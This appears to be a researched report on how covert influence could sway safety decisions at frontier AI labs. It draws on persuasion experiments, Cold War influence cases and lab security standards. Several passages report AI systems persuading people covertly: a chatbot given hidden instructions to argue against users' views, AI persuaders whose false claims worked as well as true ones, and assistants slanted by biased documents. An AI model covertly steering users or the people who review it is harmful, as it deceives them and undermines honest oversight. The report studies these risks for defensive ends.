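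A fake persona like Jigar Kumar would not last long on a lab's staff chat, because coworkers could easily check whether he worked there. A closer parallel to XZ Utils would be a small team that maintains an important safety test and starts getting complaints from outside researchers that its threshold is out of date. Some of those researchers might be invented, with nothing behind them but an email address. Nobody has reported such a case, and the XZ Utils campaign sought access to code rather than a change in anyone's judgement of a risk.

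### A source that always says no

A simple model shows how slow pressure could add up. Measure each employee's support for delaying a release from 0 (release now) to 1 (definitely delay), and suppose that the average starts at 0.70. Each week, staff give 98% of the weight to what they already think and 2% to a source that always says 0:

new support = 0.98 × old support + 0.02 × 0

If support starts at 70% and falls by 2% of its current level each week, it is 0.70 × 0.98ᵗ after *t* weeks. It drops below 50% in week 17 and reaches about 24% after a year. One persistent colleague could cause this decline, or twenty invented accounts with the same combined effect.

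Now suppose that staff also give 8% weight each week to the judgement they made at the start, before hearing the source:

new support = 0.90 × old support + 0.08 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0

Support for delay stops changing at 0.56, where the 10% of it that staff give up each week equals the 0.056 they regain from their first judgement. Support therefore remains above half.

| Week | Without the first judgement | With 8% weight on it |
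|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 17 | 0.497 | 0.58 |
| 26 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 52 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

Long-run support depends on the ratio of the two weights. Starting from 0.70, support stays above one half only if staff weight their first judgement more than two and a half times as heavily as the source. This is one reason to have reviewers record an independent judgement before they discuss a case.

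Morris DeGroot published an averaging model like this one in 1974, and Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen later added people's attachment to their first opinions. The version here leaves out nearly everything else about a lab. It assumes that no new test results arrive, that everyone hears the source and trusts it equally, and that nobody argues back or gets tired of a colleague who has said the same thing for a year. Adding an equally stubborn source that always says 1 would pull support to 0.50, not back to 0.70. An average of 0.70 could mean that all staff mildly favour delay or that they are bitterly divided, and in both cases the chief executive could still decide against delay.

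The 2% is the weakest part, because it is invented. Field studies give some idea of what a realistic figure might be.

### How far covert persuasion moves people

During the 2016 US presidential election, Russian operators ran Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary Americans. Gregory Eady and colleagues matched survey answers from nearly 1,500 American users with the posts that could have appeared in their feeds, and published the results in *Nature Communications* in 2023. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and strong Republicans saw the most. In the last month of the campaign, users' feeds contained an average of about four posts a day from the Russian accounts and more than a hundred from national news media. Eady's team found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

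The study covered one platform and could have missed small effects. It also did not measure the effect of the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked, which got far more press coverage. Still, accounts competing with a hundred news posts a day probably did not get anything like a steady 2% of people's attention and trust.

A chatbot that someone uses every day might do better. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come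 up naturally. The other participants used a normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary).

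One reason was that the subject rarely came up. Participants had been paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers added economic news and suggested topics when they saw that the chatbot was getting few openings. Even so, it mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Rarity was not the only reason, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did get the covert argument. This is probably because a passing remark in a chat about household budgets is a weak way to change anyone's mind.

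Participants in the covert group were also slightly more likely than users of the normal chatbot to find the service biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it.

These results suggest that the opinion model's 2% weekly weight is much too high for this kind of pressure. Eight weeks of pressure cut support by ten points in the model, compared with an estimated one point in the experiment. A weekly weight of about 0.18% would match the experiment. Support for delay would then still be at 0.64 after a year and would take more than three and a half years to fall below one half. The comparison is rough because the experiment's true effect could easily be zero or as high as 3.7 points. If it were 3.7 points, support would fall below one half in week 50.

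Open persuasion by AI is different from creating a false impression of what others think. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people compete to change British participants' opinions on policy in written conversations of about 15 minutes. The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with an AI model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence.

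The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they could write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, that number fell to about 12, and the best-coached debaters matched them. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell which partners had made things up.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that AI is good at open persuasion. It tested seven models on political issues and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

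### From voters to safety reviewers

No published experiment appears to have tested covert persuasion on lab staff, so everything here is extrapolation. Their expertise should help them resist it. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is modest, and neither group included specialists.

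Specialists can be very hard to persuade. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records spent months discussing the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median estimate ended at 3% and the forecasters' at 0.38%, and there was little sign that either group had persuaded the other. A few fake accounts would probably change specialists' minds even less than open argument with well-informed people does.

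However, the biggest obstacle in the basic income study, that voters almost never asked their chatbot about economic policy, would not exist at a lab, where safety staff discuss the risks of the next model all day. Staff also hear about these risks from people they trust, whereas Hackenburg's persuaders were all strangers to their audience. A one-point shift in public opinion can decide only a very close election, but in an advisory group split five to four, one person changing their mind reverses the recommendation.

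AI assistants should be considered separately because staff may raise the decision with them directly, for example by asking for a summary of 200 pages of test results. Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment that resembles this situation more closely than their main one. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it positively or to give a balanced view. The positive version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert argument about basic income, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

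Writing assistants can have a similar effect. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant suggested text favouring one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their opinions in a later survey had also moved towards it. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased. A drafting tool that suggested "within expected range" rather than "unexplained" could influence both the report and the person writing it.

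Lab staff mostly use their own company's models, so a sponsor would have to tamper with the model, its instructions or the documents it reads. The documents look like the easiest target, because an assistant that searches the web can pick up material that someone has shared selectively and repeat it in a neutral tone. Velez and colleagues think biased sources might have more effect than the hidden instructions they tested. They also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so an auditor can ask the same questions repeatedly and look for a change. A lab could do this more easily than an outsider.

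### Two campaigns aimed at the public

The two China-linked campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report targeted the public, not lab staff. According to the report, the accounts that blamed data centres for electricity prices probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The accounts posed as Americans and attached comments and cartoons to genuine news stories about the power grid. One of the team's work reports described how to build believable personas out of everyday life and have the accounts respond to each other so that the activity would look spontaneous.

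The operators of the other campaign, which attacked American tariffs and technology policy, used vocabulary typical of China's public security system. One operator called the campaign's accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters who flood a platform. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

Neither campaign spread far. OpenAI put the activity in Category One, the lowest of six levels on a scale researchers use to measure how far an operation spreads. The posts stayed on one platform, X, and most got little or no visible response. No genuine account with a large following picked up the false story about stolen ChatGPT data.

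The company compared this with a 2022 campaign in which a pro-China network attacked Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian company planning a processing plant in Texas. That campaign is relevant because it used false accounts against a private competitor in an industry that Beijing considers strategic, though it targeted Lynas's reputation rather than the judgement of its staff.

Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with the political fund Leading the Future, runs campaigns within the United States. It planned to advertise in favour of federal rather than state regulation of AI, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies working for the group had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. One of the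 agencies had offered Lorenz a deal.

An advertisement that names its sponsor is ordinary politics, but a paid video that looks like the influencer's own opinion is an influence operation if viewers don't learn who paid for it. A staff member at one agency said the aim was to shift the debate subtly.

The group's best-documented reach comes from advertising other than the influencer videos. It claims more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group's sign-up advertisements had 10 million to 12 million views by the beginning of March and cost $500,000 to $600,000, or about a dollar per supporter. The supporters were presumably real people who chose to sign up, but their number reflects the advertising budget more than how strongly they feel. There seems to be no comparable public data on the influencer videos, and no measurement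 of whether they changed anyone's opinion.

Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, reported that Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, also linked Build American AI to two X accounts on opposite sides of the debate. One mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them and posted violent imagery. If the link is real, the second account gave a false impression of what worried people are like, which could make a cautious employee reluctant to be associated with them.

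Real dissent attracts the same suspicion. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone within years. The message got more than 100 million views on X in a day, and conspiracy theories about it followed. Obsolete replied that if anyone could buy that much attention, the AI industry would have a much better image.

In its one argument about lab staff, Obsolete suspects that OpenAI distances itself from Leading the Future because of its own employees, who are hard to replace and might object if they felt responsible for the fund's tactics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the fund $25 million, and some people who work on AI policy in Washington say congressional offices treat the fund's wishes as OpenAI's. OpenAI says it has not funded either group, that Brockman acted in a personal capacity, and that it does not direct the fund's activities.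 Obsolete is guessing about motives, and OpenAI's account may be true.

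## How states tried to steer scientists during the Cold War

The scientists who built nuclear weapons, or advised governments on controlling them, were in a somewhat similar position to frontier lab staff. They belonged to small expert groups whose advice few outsiders could check, and foreign governments cared a great deal about their conclusions. Confessions, defectors, intercepted messages and opened archives have revealed much of what those governments tried. It is harder to establish whether these efforts changed any decisions, because officials rarely recorded what had changed their minds.

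### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933 and later worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He volunteered to help Soviet intelligence after joining Britain's atomic research in 1941. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses* reproduces part of the confession he dictated in January 1950, in which he said he had first meant only to tell the Soviet authorities that the project existed. When they asked for more, he gave it, and he later described the design of the plutonium bomb. He last handed over information in early 1949.

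Theodore Hall approached the Soviets in 1944, when he was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, he said in 1997 that he had acted because he worried about "the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if an economic depression followed the war, and that he had expected "a very limited contact". Two reporters who investigated the case found that he gave a former roommate a written description of implosion, a new way of setting off a bomb, and that the roommate took it to a Soviet officer in New York.

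Both men were spies. The Soviet Union wanted information from them and did not ask them to change any decision in Washington or London. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and historians often estimate that the spying saved it a year or two.

Fuchs's exposure helped push the United States towards an all-out hydrogen bomb programme, which Moscow can't have wanted. Four days after Fuchs confessed, President Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue. A 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists leaves open whether the case influenced that order, but concludes that it "definitely influenced" a second order, six weeks later, for the all-out programme. Truman had other reasons too, above all the Soviet atomic test.

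Fuchs's conviction rested solely on his confession, according to The National Archives, and MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* adds that he never told the whole story. American codebreakers had found signs of him in Soviet messages, but the messages were too secret to use in court. The messages also pointed to Hall, whom the National Security Agency identified as the agent "Mlad", or "youngster", according to The Moscow Times' *US Files Reveal Extent of Soviet Infiltration*. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, the Nuclear Museum notes. In a 1997 statement, he explained why he had contacted a Soviet agent but did not admit to any particular act of espionage.

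Hall's fear of a monopoly was reasonable, and people who never spied had similar worries. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. They refused, and agreed to make sure he wasn't leaking secrets to the Russians. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Security officers there had a file of allegations that he planned to take the secrets to the Soviets. He later said he had shown that much of it was false.

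Plenty of lab employees similarly believe that no single company or country should control AI. They might want to publish more research, release model weights or share safety methods with Chinese labs, and a foreign intelligence service could offer them a secret way to act on this belief. Screening staff for their opinions would be a poor defence, since it would have flagged Bohr and Rotblat along with Hall. The relevant difference was that Hall secretly met an agent of a foreign government.

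Hall and Fuchs expected to control how much information they gave away. A safety researcher who privately briefs a sympathetic foreign official about a debate over releasing a model may expect the same and find it just as hard to stop.

### A front organisation on each side

The World Peace Council grew out of a Soviet-backed peace congress in 1949. Its first president was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Nobel Prize-winning scientist who was then running France's atomic energy programme. In March 1950 the movement launched the Stockholm Appeal, which demanded a ban on atomic weapons when the United States had far more of them than the Soviet Union. The organisers claimed that about 500 million people signed, including much of the adult Soviet population.

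Most of the council's money came from Moscow, partly through a Soviet "peace fund" that collected contributions from citizens and workplaces. In 1989 the council acknowledged that the Soviet Union had provided about 90% of its funding. Its leaders must have known roughly how closely they were tied to Moscow, and Joliot-Curie was openly a communist. But many of the people who signed the appeal simply didn't want an atomic war.

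The French government dismissed Joliot-Curie in April 1950. In the United States, the historian and civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois led a group that circulated the appeal, and prosecutors charged him with failing to register as a foreign agent. The judge threw out the case in November 1951 because prosecutors had shown that the group's opinions matched those of the movement abroad, but not that anyone abroad directed the group. The State Department still denied Du Bois a passport for much of the 1950s.

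No Western government gave up atomic weapons because of the appeal. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that the Soviet-backed campaign hurt independent peace groups because it let opponents dismiss anyone who favoured disarmament as a communist.

The Congress for Cultural Freedom was the American counterpart. It began with a meeting in West Berlin in June 1950 and tried to win over intellectuals, especially on the left, who might otherwise be neutral in the Cold War or sympathetic to communism. It published magazines such as *Encounter* and organized conferences, including one on science and freedom held for scientists in Hamburg in 1953. Its manager, Michael Josselson, worked for the CIA.

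The CIA hid its payments behind foundations. Some, such as the Farfield Foundation, existed mainly to pass on the CIA's money, while others were real charities that mixed it with their own. A writer who asked who was paying could therefore be given the plausible name of a wealthy American donor.

A few participants knew about the CIA's involvement, more suspected it, and many had no idea. At the Berlin meeting, the East German official Gerhart Eisler called the delegates "literary apes" and "American secret police", according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Campaigning Culture and the Global Cold War*. The accusation was easy to dismiss because it was propaganda from an obvious enemy, but Eisler was right that American intelligence was involved.

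The CIA's control was limited. Lobster's *The Organising of Intellectual Consensus* argues that the agency promoted and manipulated existing left-wing opinions rather than creating them. Some members also resisted the Paris headquarters. In 1955 the critic Diana Trilling complained that she could hardly imagine a programme for the American branch that "at once satisfies Paris and my own conscience", according to a declassified CIA history released by the US National Archives.

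*The New York Times* reported in 1966 that the CIA had secretly supported the congress, and the agency arranged to separate from it that year. In early 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* revealed that the CIA had funded an American student organisation through foundations that had also funded the congress. A former CIA official then wrote that one of *Encounter*'s editors had been an agent. Two of its editors, the poet Stephen Spender and Frank Kermode, resigned. Spender said that others had assured him the money was clean. The congress changed its name, relied on money from the Ford Foundation and closed in 1979.

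In *Origins of the Congress of Cultural Freedom, 1949-50 Cultural Cold War*, an article from the CIA's history staff, Warner (1995) credits the congress with helping to reduce communism's appeal to artists and intellectuals. The agency was therefore judging its own work. Many intellectuals abandoned communism after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, which they would have known about without reading *Encounter*. The harm done by exposing the CIA's role is more obvious, because readers then wondered whether the CIA had paid for the work of people who had written exactly what they believed.

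### The claim that the KGB invented nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to cool the Earth and ruin harvests. It became famous in 1983, as NATO prepared to put new American missiles in Western Europe and millions of people protested.

Sergei Tretyakov, a senior Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, said the KGB had created the theory. The FBI's *Higher Education and National Security* (2011) repeats his story as fact. In this account, the KGB ordered the Soviet Academy of Sciences to write a report that would frighten the Western public and keep the missiles out, then had it published in a Swedish journal. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream* (2025) also describes the theory as part of a KGB operation.

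Tretyakov had not worked on the operation. The science writer Matt Ridley, who is sympathetic to the claim, reports that Tretyakov based it on what colleagues had told him and on research at a Russian spy school. Intelligence officers have reasons to boast to one another, and trainees hear about famous successes.

The story combines three separate issues: whether the KGB caused the finding, whether the Soviet state amplified it, and whether it was true.

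The KGB probably played little part in starting the research on nuclear winter. According to Brian Martin's *Nuclear winter* (1988), the editors of the Swedish journal *Ambio* asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about the atmosphere for a special issue on nuclear war in 1982. Crutzen had recently been collecting smoke from forest fires in Brazil. He worried that an American report from 1975 had concentrated on dust and neglected smoke, as Spencer Weart recounts in *The Discovery of Global Warming*. Meanwhile, an American group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan was applying what it had learned from dust storms on Mars, and it added smoke to its calculations after Crutzen and John Birks published their article.

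Tretyakov's version doesn't match this. He described a Soviet study of the "dirt and debris" that explosions would throw into the air, while Crutzen and Birks wrote about smoke from fires. The timing is also wrong, since Soviet scientists presented their first model of nuclear winter in August 1983, a year after the *Ambio* article. The CIA's secret assessment *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) concluded that the Soviet work came "almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models". The analysts had talked to a Soviet defector who knew the researchers, and they would have had every reason to report any sign that the KGB had invented the theory.

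A KGB officer may still have encouraged someone to take an interest in the subject, but nobody has produced a document showing this. Such documents exist for other operations. For example, the KGB (1987) wrote to Bulgarian State Security asking for help with covert campaigns about the origin of AIDS and American missile defence.

The evidence that the Soviet state amplified the finding is much better. The CIA described a large, coordinated propaganda campaign aimed mainly at scientists abroad, who were meant to persuade Western voters and politicians that the United States had too many weapons. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy, led the effort. Soviet hosts sometimes drafted a conference's final report before their foreign guests arrived. The main Soviet modeller, Vladimir Aleksandrov, testified to a US congressional subcommittee.

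Aleksandrov's model had a serious error. Goure (1986) explained in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* that Aleksandrov and his colleague Georgiy Stenchikov had treated dust as if it absorbed sunlight like smoke. The Soviet simulation showed the United States cooling by about 40°C, while Western models that included the oceans showed about 10°C.

In 1985 Stenchikov and an East German colleague reduced the smoke's optical depth, a measure of how much light it blocks, from 7 to 2.2. The share of light that gets through falls exponentially with optical depth:

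share of light that gets through = e^(−optical depth)

For sunlight from directly overhead, the change raised that share from about 0.1% to 11%. Goure found that Soviet publications kept using the earlier results anyway. The CIA reported that Soviet scientists admitted their errors in private while defending the official position in public.

Soviet spokesmen also claimed to have confirmed the American findings independently. But the Soviet work used American assumptions about smoke and a climate model derived from an American one, so its results were only partly independent.

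The CIA and Goure, whose study the US Defense Nuclear Agency paid for, had an interest in making Soviet science look bad. The CIA's analysts did acknowledge that a few Western scientists considered the Soviet work original and useful, and that Soviet scientists weren't the only ones who overstated their conclusions.

None of this settles whether nuclear winter would happen. American government scientists took the danger seriously at the time. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes a 1983 study from the Livermore weapons laboratory that found a nuclear exchange could "dramatically affect the atmosphere's temperature". Later work softened the most extreme forecasts. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that a committee convened by the US National Academies decided in 2025 that too much remained uncertain to say how severe the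 effects would be. Studies largely agree that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about how much would get there. University scientists generally warn of severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American weapons generally doubt it.

The campaign did not get Moscow the decision it wanted, and the first missiles reached West Germany in November 1983. Two years later the Pentagon told Congress that the United States could not relax its standards for deterrence, and complained that the Soviets had chosen "to mirror back to us our own technical analysis" and use it for propaganda (Scouras, Ice and Proper, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, 2024).

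The idea of nuclear winter may have had more effect inside the Soviet Union than abroad. Knoblauch (2014), a review of the historian Paul Rubinson's work, describes how Soviet dissidents used the idea to criticise their government, which tried one of them, Vladimir Brodsky, for "aggravated hooliganism". Rubinson also concluded that some Soviet leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev, listened to the warnings about nuclear winter.

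A lab could face the same problem if a rival state used fake accounts to spread a genuine test result that made the lab's new model look dangerous. The lab would be right to ignore how often its staff saw the result in their feeds. It would still have to repeat the test, because knowing that a rival wanted people to believe the result would not show whether it was correct.

### Pugwash and the seismic stations

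Velikhov also took part in a project that probably made nuclear weapons easier to control, which is why contacts between Soviet and Western scientists are so hard to classify.

The best-known contacts were the Pugwash conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists first met in July 1957. Joseph Rotblat helped organise the meeting, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it. The scientists talked in private about nuclear weapons and took the arguments home to their governments. Western participants generally came as individuals, but Soviet participants needed the Communist Party's approval to travel and could expect officials to question them afterwards.

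Western officials therefore suspected that Moscow was using the conferences. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a report treating the conferences as an opportunity for Soviet propaganda. A scientist's opinions and associations could be dangerous in this period. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, had lost his security clearance after a hearing in 1954. Rotblat later said that a few of the Soviet participants had obviously come to push the party line, but most were genuine scientists and behaved like it.

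Suspicion on both sides lasted into the 1980s. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the American climate scientist Michael MacCracken once invited the Soviet scientist Aleksandrov to brunch with some local clergy, then read in his hometown paper that a Soviet scientist had given a "secret talk". Three months later, in Moscow, Aleksandrov introduced him to an "Uncle Yuri", presumably from the KGB, who wanted to hear about the talk. Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid in 1985.

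Matthew Evangelista, who studies the history of arms control, argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that these contacts changed Soviet policy. Missile defence is one of his main examples. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overcome them. Most Soviet officials thought this was absurd because they believed defences saved lives. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument when American leaders put it to him in 1967. But some of the Soviet scientists came to accept it and repeated it in Moscow, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

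The seismic project is an even clearer example. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could reliably detect Soviet cheating. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with Velikhov's Academy to put monitoring equipment near each country's main test site. That July American scientists began recording in Kazakhstan, near a test site that the Soviet military had kept closed to foreigners for decades.

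Moscow clearly hoped the project would put pressure on Washington to stop testing. Critics in the Reagan administration could point out that the instruments proved little about cheating while the Soviets were not testing. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their equipment during explosions. The United States continued testing until 1992.

Even so, the recordings helped seismologists understand how well they could detect small explosions in the region. The Soviet government had also long refused to allow this kind of monitoring before it accepted the project, and in 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites. Evangelista gives the scientists much of the credit for persuading Gorbachev to accept foreign monitoring.

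Sceptics think he gives them too much credit. The Soviet missile defence system around Moscow worked badly and the Americans had begun building their own, so the Kremlin had a good reason to accept limits regardless of what scientists argued at conferences. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline explains most of Gorbachev's retreat from the Cold War, because the Soviet Union could no longer afford to compete.

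Economic decline convincingly explains why Gorbachev would want cheaper security, but it explains much less well why he let a private American group put seismometers in Kazakhstan. Evangelista's account of who talked to whom seems to explain that decision better. The two explanations are harder to separate for the missile defence treaty.

The American side of the seismic project doesn't meet the definition of an influence operation, since the group, its purpose and the agreement were all public. Moscow's wish for a test ban was public too. At Pugwash, a Soviet delegate with secret instructions could be an agent of influence while a colleague at the same meeting was not. Western governments could have blocked both delegates by banning the meetings, but that would also have cut off the Americans who were changing Soviet minds.

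### What an incomplete record can support

These cases provide much better evidence about who was behind an effort than about what it achieved.

| Case | What the sponsor wanted | Evidence of the sponsor's role | Evidence of an effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and Hall | Soviet Union: bomb designs | Strong, from a confession and intercepted messages | Fuchs's exposure probably sped up the American hydrogen bomb |
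| World Peace Council | Soviet Union: a ban on atomic weapons | Strong, including its own admission | Little, and it may have hurt independent campaigners |
| Congress for Cultural Freedom | CIA: intellectuals on the West's side | Strong, from the CIA's own records | Unclear, with no single decision to examine |
| Nuclear winter | Soviet Union: fewer American weapons | Good for amplifying the theory, poor for inventing it | Little in the West, possibly some in Moscow |
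| Pugwash | Soviet Union: Western restraint | Good for control over who attended, patchy for instructions | Moderate, mostly on Soviet policy |
| Seismic project | Soviet Union: an end to American tests | Open | Moderate on Soviet monitoring policy, little on American tests |

In nearly all of these Cold War cases, the sponsor found people who already held a useful opinion and gave them money, an audience or a secret channel. Creating a new opinion among experts seems to have been much harder. A state that wanted to influence a frontier AI lab would probably also start with staff who already half agreed with it, although this is an analogy from a handful of cases.

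The six cases are famous because someone confessed, defected, broke a code or traced the money, so they can't show how often such efforts succeed. Attempts that failed early may survive only as a line in a closed file, if at all. Officers may also have exaggerated their successes to help their careers, as Tretyakov's colleagues may have done. Missing failures make covert influence look more effective than it was, while successes that were never exposed make it look less effective, and nobody knows which gap in the record is larger.

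Hall's case suggests how long a secret can last. He had a long career as a biologist in Cambridge before the United States released the intercepted messages in the 1990s, about 50 years after he met the Soviet officer. The secrets he handed over still left codebreakers more to find than arguments in a meeting would have.

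## What lab security standards protect and what they leave out

Frontier labs have built most of their defences to prevent theft, such as of a model's weights or the method for training it. The main published standards therefore rate a lab by the most capable thief it could probably stop. Some of the measures these standards recommend would also make it harder to influence a safety decision, but others would make no difference, and a few could make it easier.

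### Five attackers and five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the usual scale for lab security. It defines five sizes of attack by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each has a matching security level, a set of measures that should stop an attack of that size.

| Level | Attacker | Time and budget | Examples | What the defences should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
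| 1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | Probably stop the attack |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Probably stop most attacks |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months, up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Probably stop the attack |
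| 4 | 100 people with varied skills and a state's resources | A year, up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | Probably stop most standard operations |
| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | A few top-priority operations by the strongest states | Plausibly stop most such operations |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold or a hundredfold with each level, so a lab that moves up one level is preparing for a very different opponent. RAND's researchers think the most capable countries can run more than 100 level-four attacks a year.

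Level three covers both insiders and criminal gangs because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. An insider has much less money than a gang but may already have access to sensitive material. This level suits a disgruntled employee who acts alone. An employee working for a foreign state has an insider's access and the backing of a much richer and more patient sponsor, so a lab at level three shouldn't assume it could stop one.

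### What the levels require of staff

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale from model weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They list 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain an insight, in nine categories that range from software flaws to armed break-ins. Of these, 38 come from the 2024 report. The other six matter more for ideas than for weights, because a person can learn an idea from a short conversation or a look at a screen. Seven of the 44 are human intelligence methods, including the recruitment, placement and leverage described earlier.

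The security levels are cumulative. At level one, staff sign confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights. Level two adds security training, exit procedures, and protection for whistleblowers who report security problems. Managers also start to compartmentalise information, giving each person access only to what their work requires.

At level three, the lab needs an insider risk programme, which uses vetting, monitoring, support and reporting to guard against harm from its own staff. The lab screens new employees for sensitive jobs and randomly checks desks and devices. Software learns each account's normal activity and raises an alert when it changes. Compartments become formal, with codewords and access lists.

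Level four is much more intrusive for employees. A security team compares building-entry logs with travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages. Staff who know the most sensitive insights must disclose relationships that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. Nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. People in powerful jobs rotate and take mandatory leave, so that a stand-in has a chance to notice misuse.

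At level five, only people cleared under one country's system may see certain insights. They can't work on those insights from home, may have to live on or next to the site, and can't belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers probably already have the first two levels, and compare the third with normal practice at defence contractors. They let each lab decide which insights deserve which level, so a lab can't fail their standard the way it could fail an audit.

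Compartments are the standards' main structural defence against an employee planted by a state. At level four, the planted employee might learn everything in one compartment but couldn't collect all of the lab's insights. This limits theft, but it would help much less against influence if that one compartment held the safety tests for the next model.

### The draft standard for level five

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level into more specific requirements. The first draft, dated March 2026, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that wants labs to be able to reach level five by 2028 or 2029. The task force includes lab decision-makers, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft's acknowledgements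 list OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security among the contributors.

Under the draft, a lab would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on the job's access to the most dangerous models and to security-critical infrastructure. Everybody would fill in a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators would also interview the employee and people who know them. The lab would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

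Monitoring would begin with periodic criminal record checks and account audits, and increase to close observation of how top-level staff use restricted systems. Staff at the third level would also have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the fourth would have to give notice of travel. At the fifth, some restrictions would continue after staff left the company.

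The draft also calls for dual authorisation, under which two people must approve operations on the protected models and on the encryption keys that guard them. At least one person from the top sensitivity level would have to take part whenever anyone handled the weights. Two such people would have to be present in the most secure rooms, and they would escort everyone else, including staff from the level just below.

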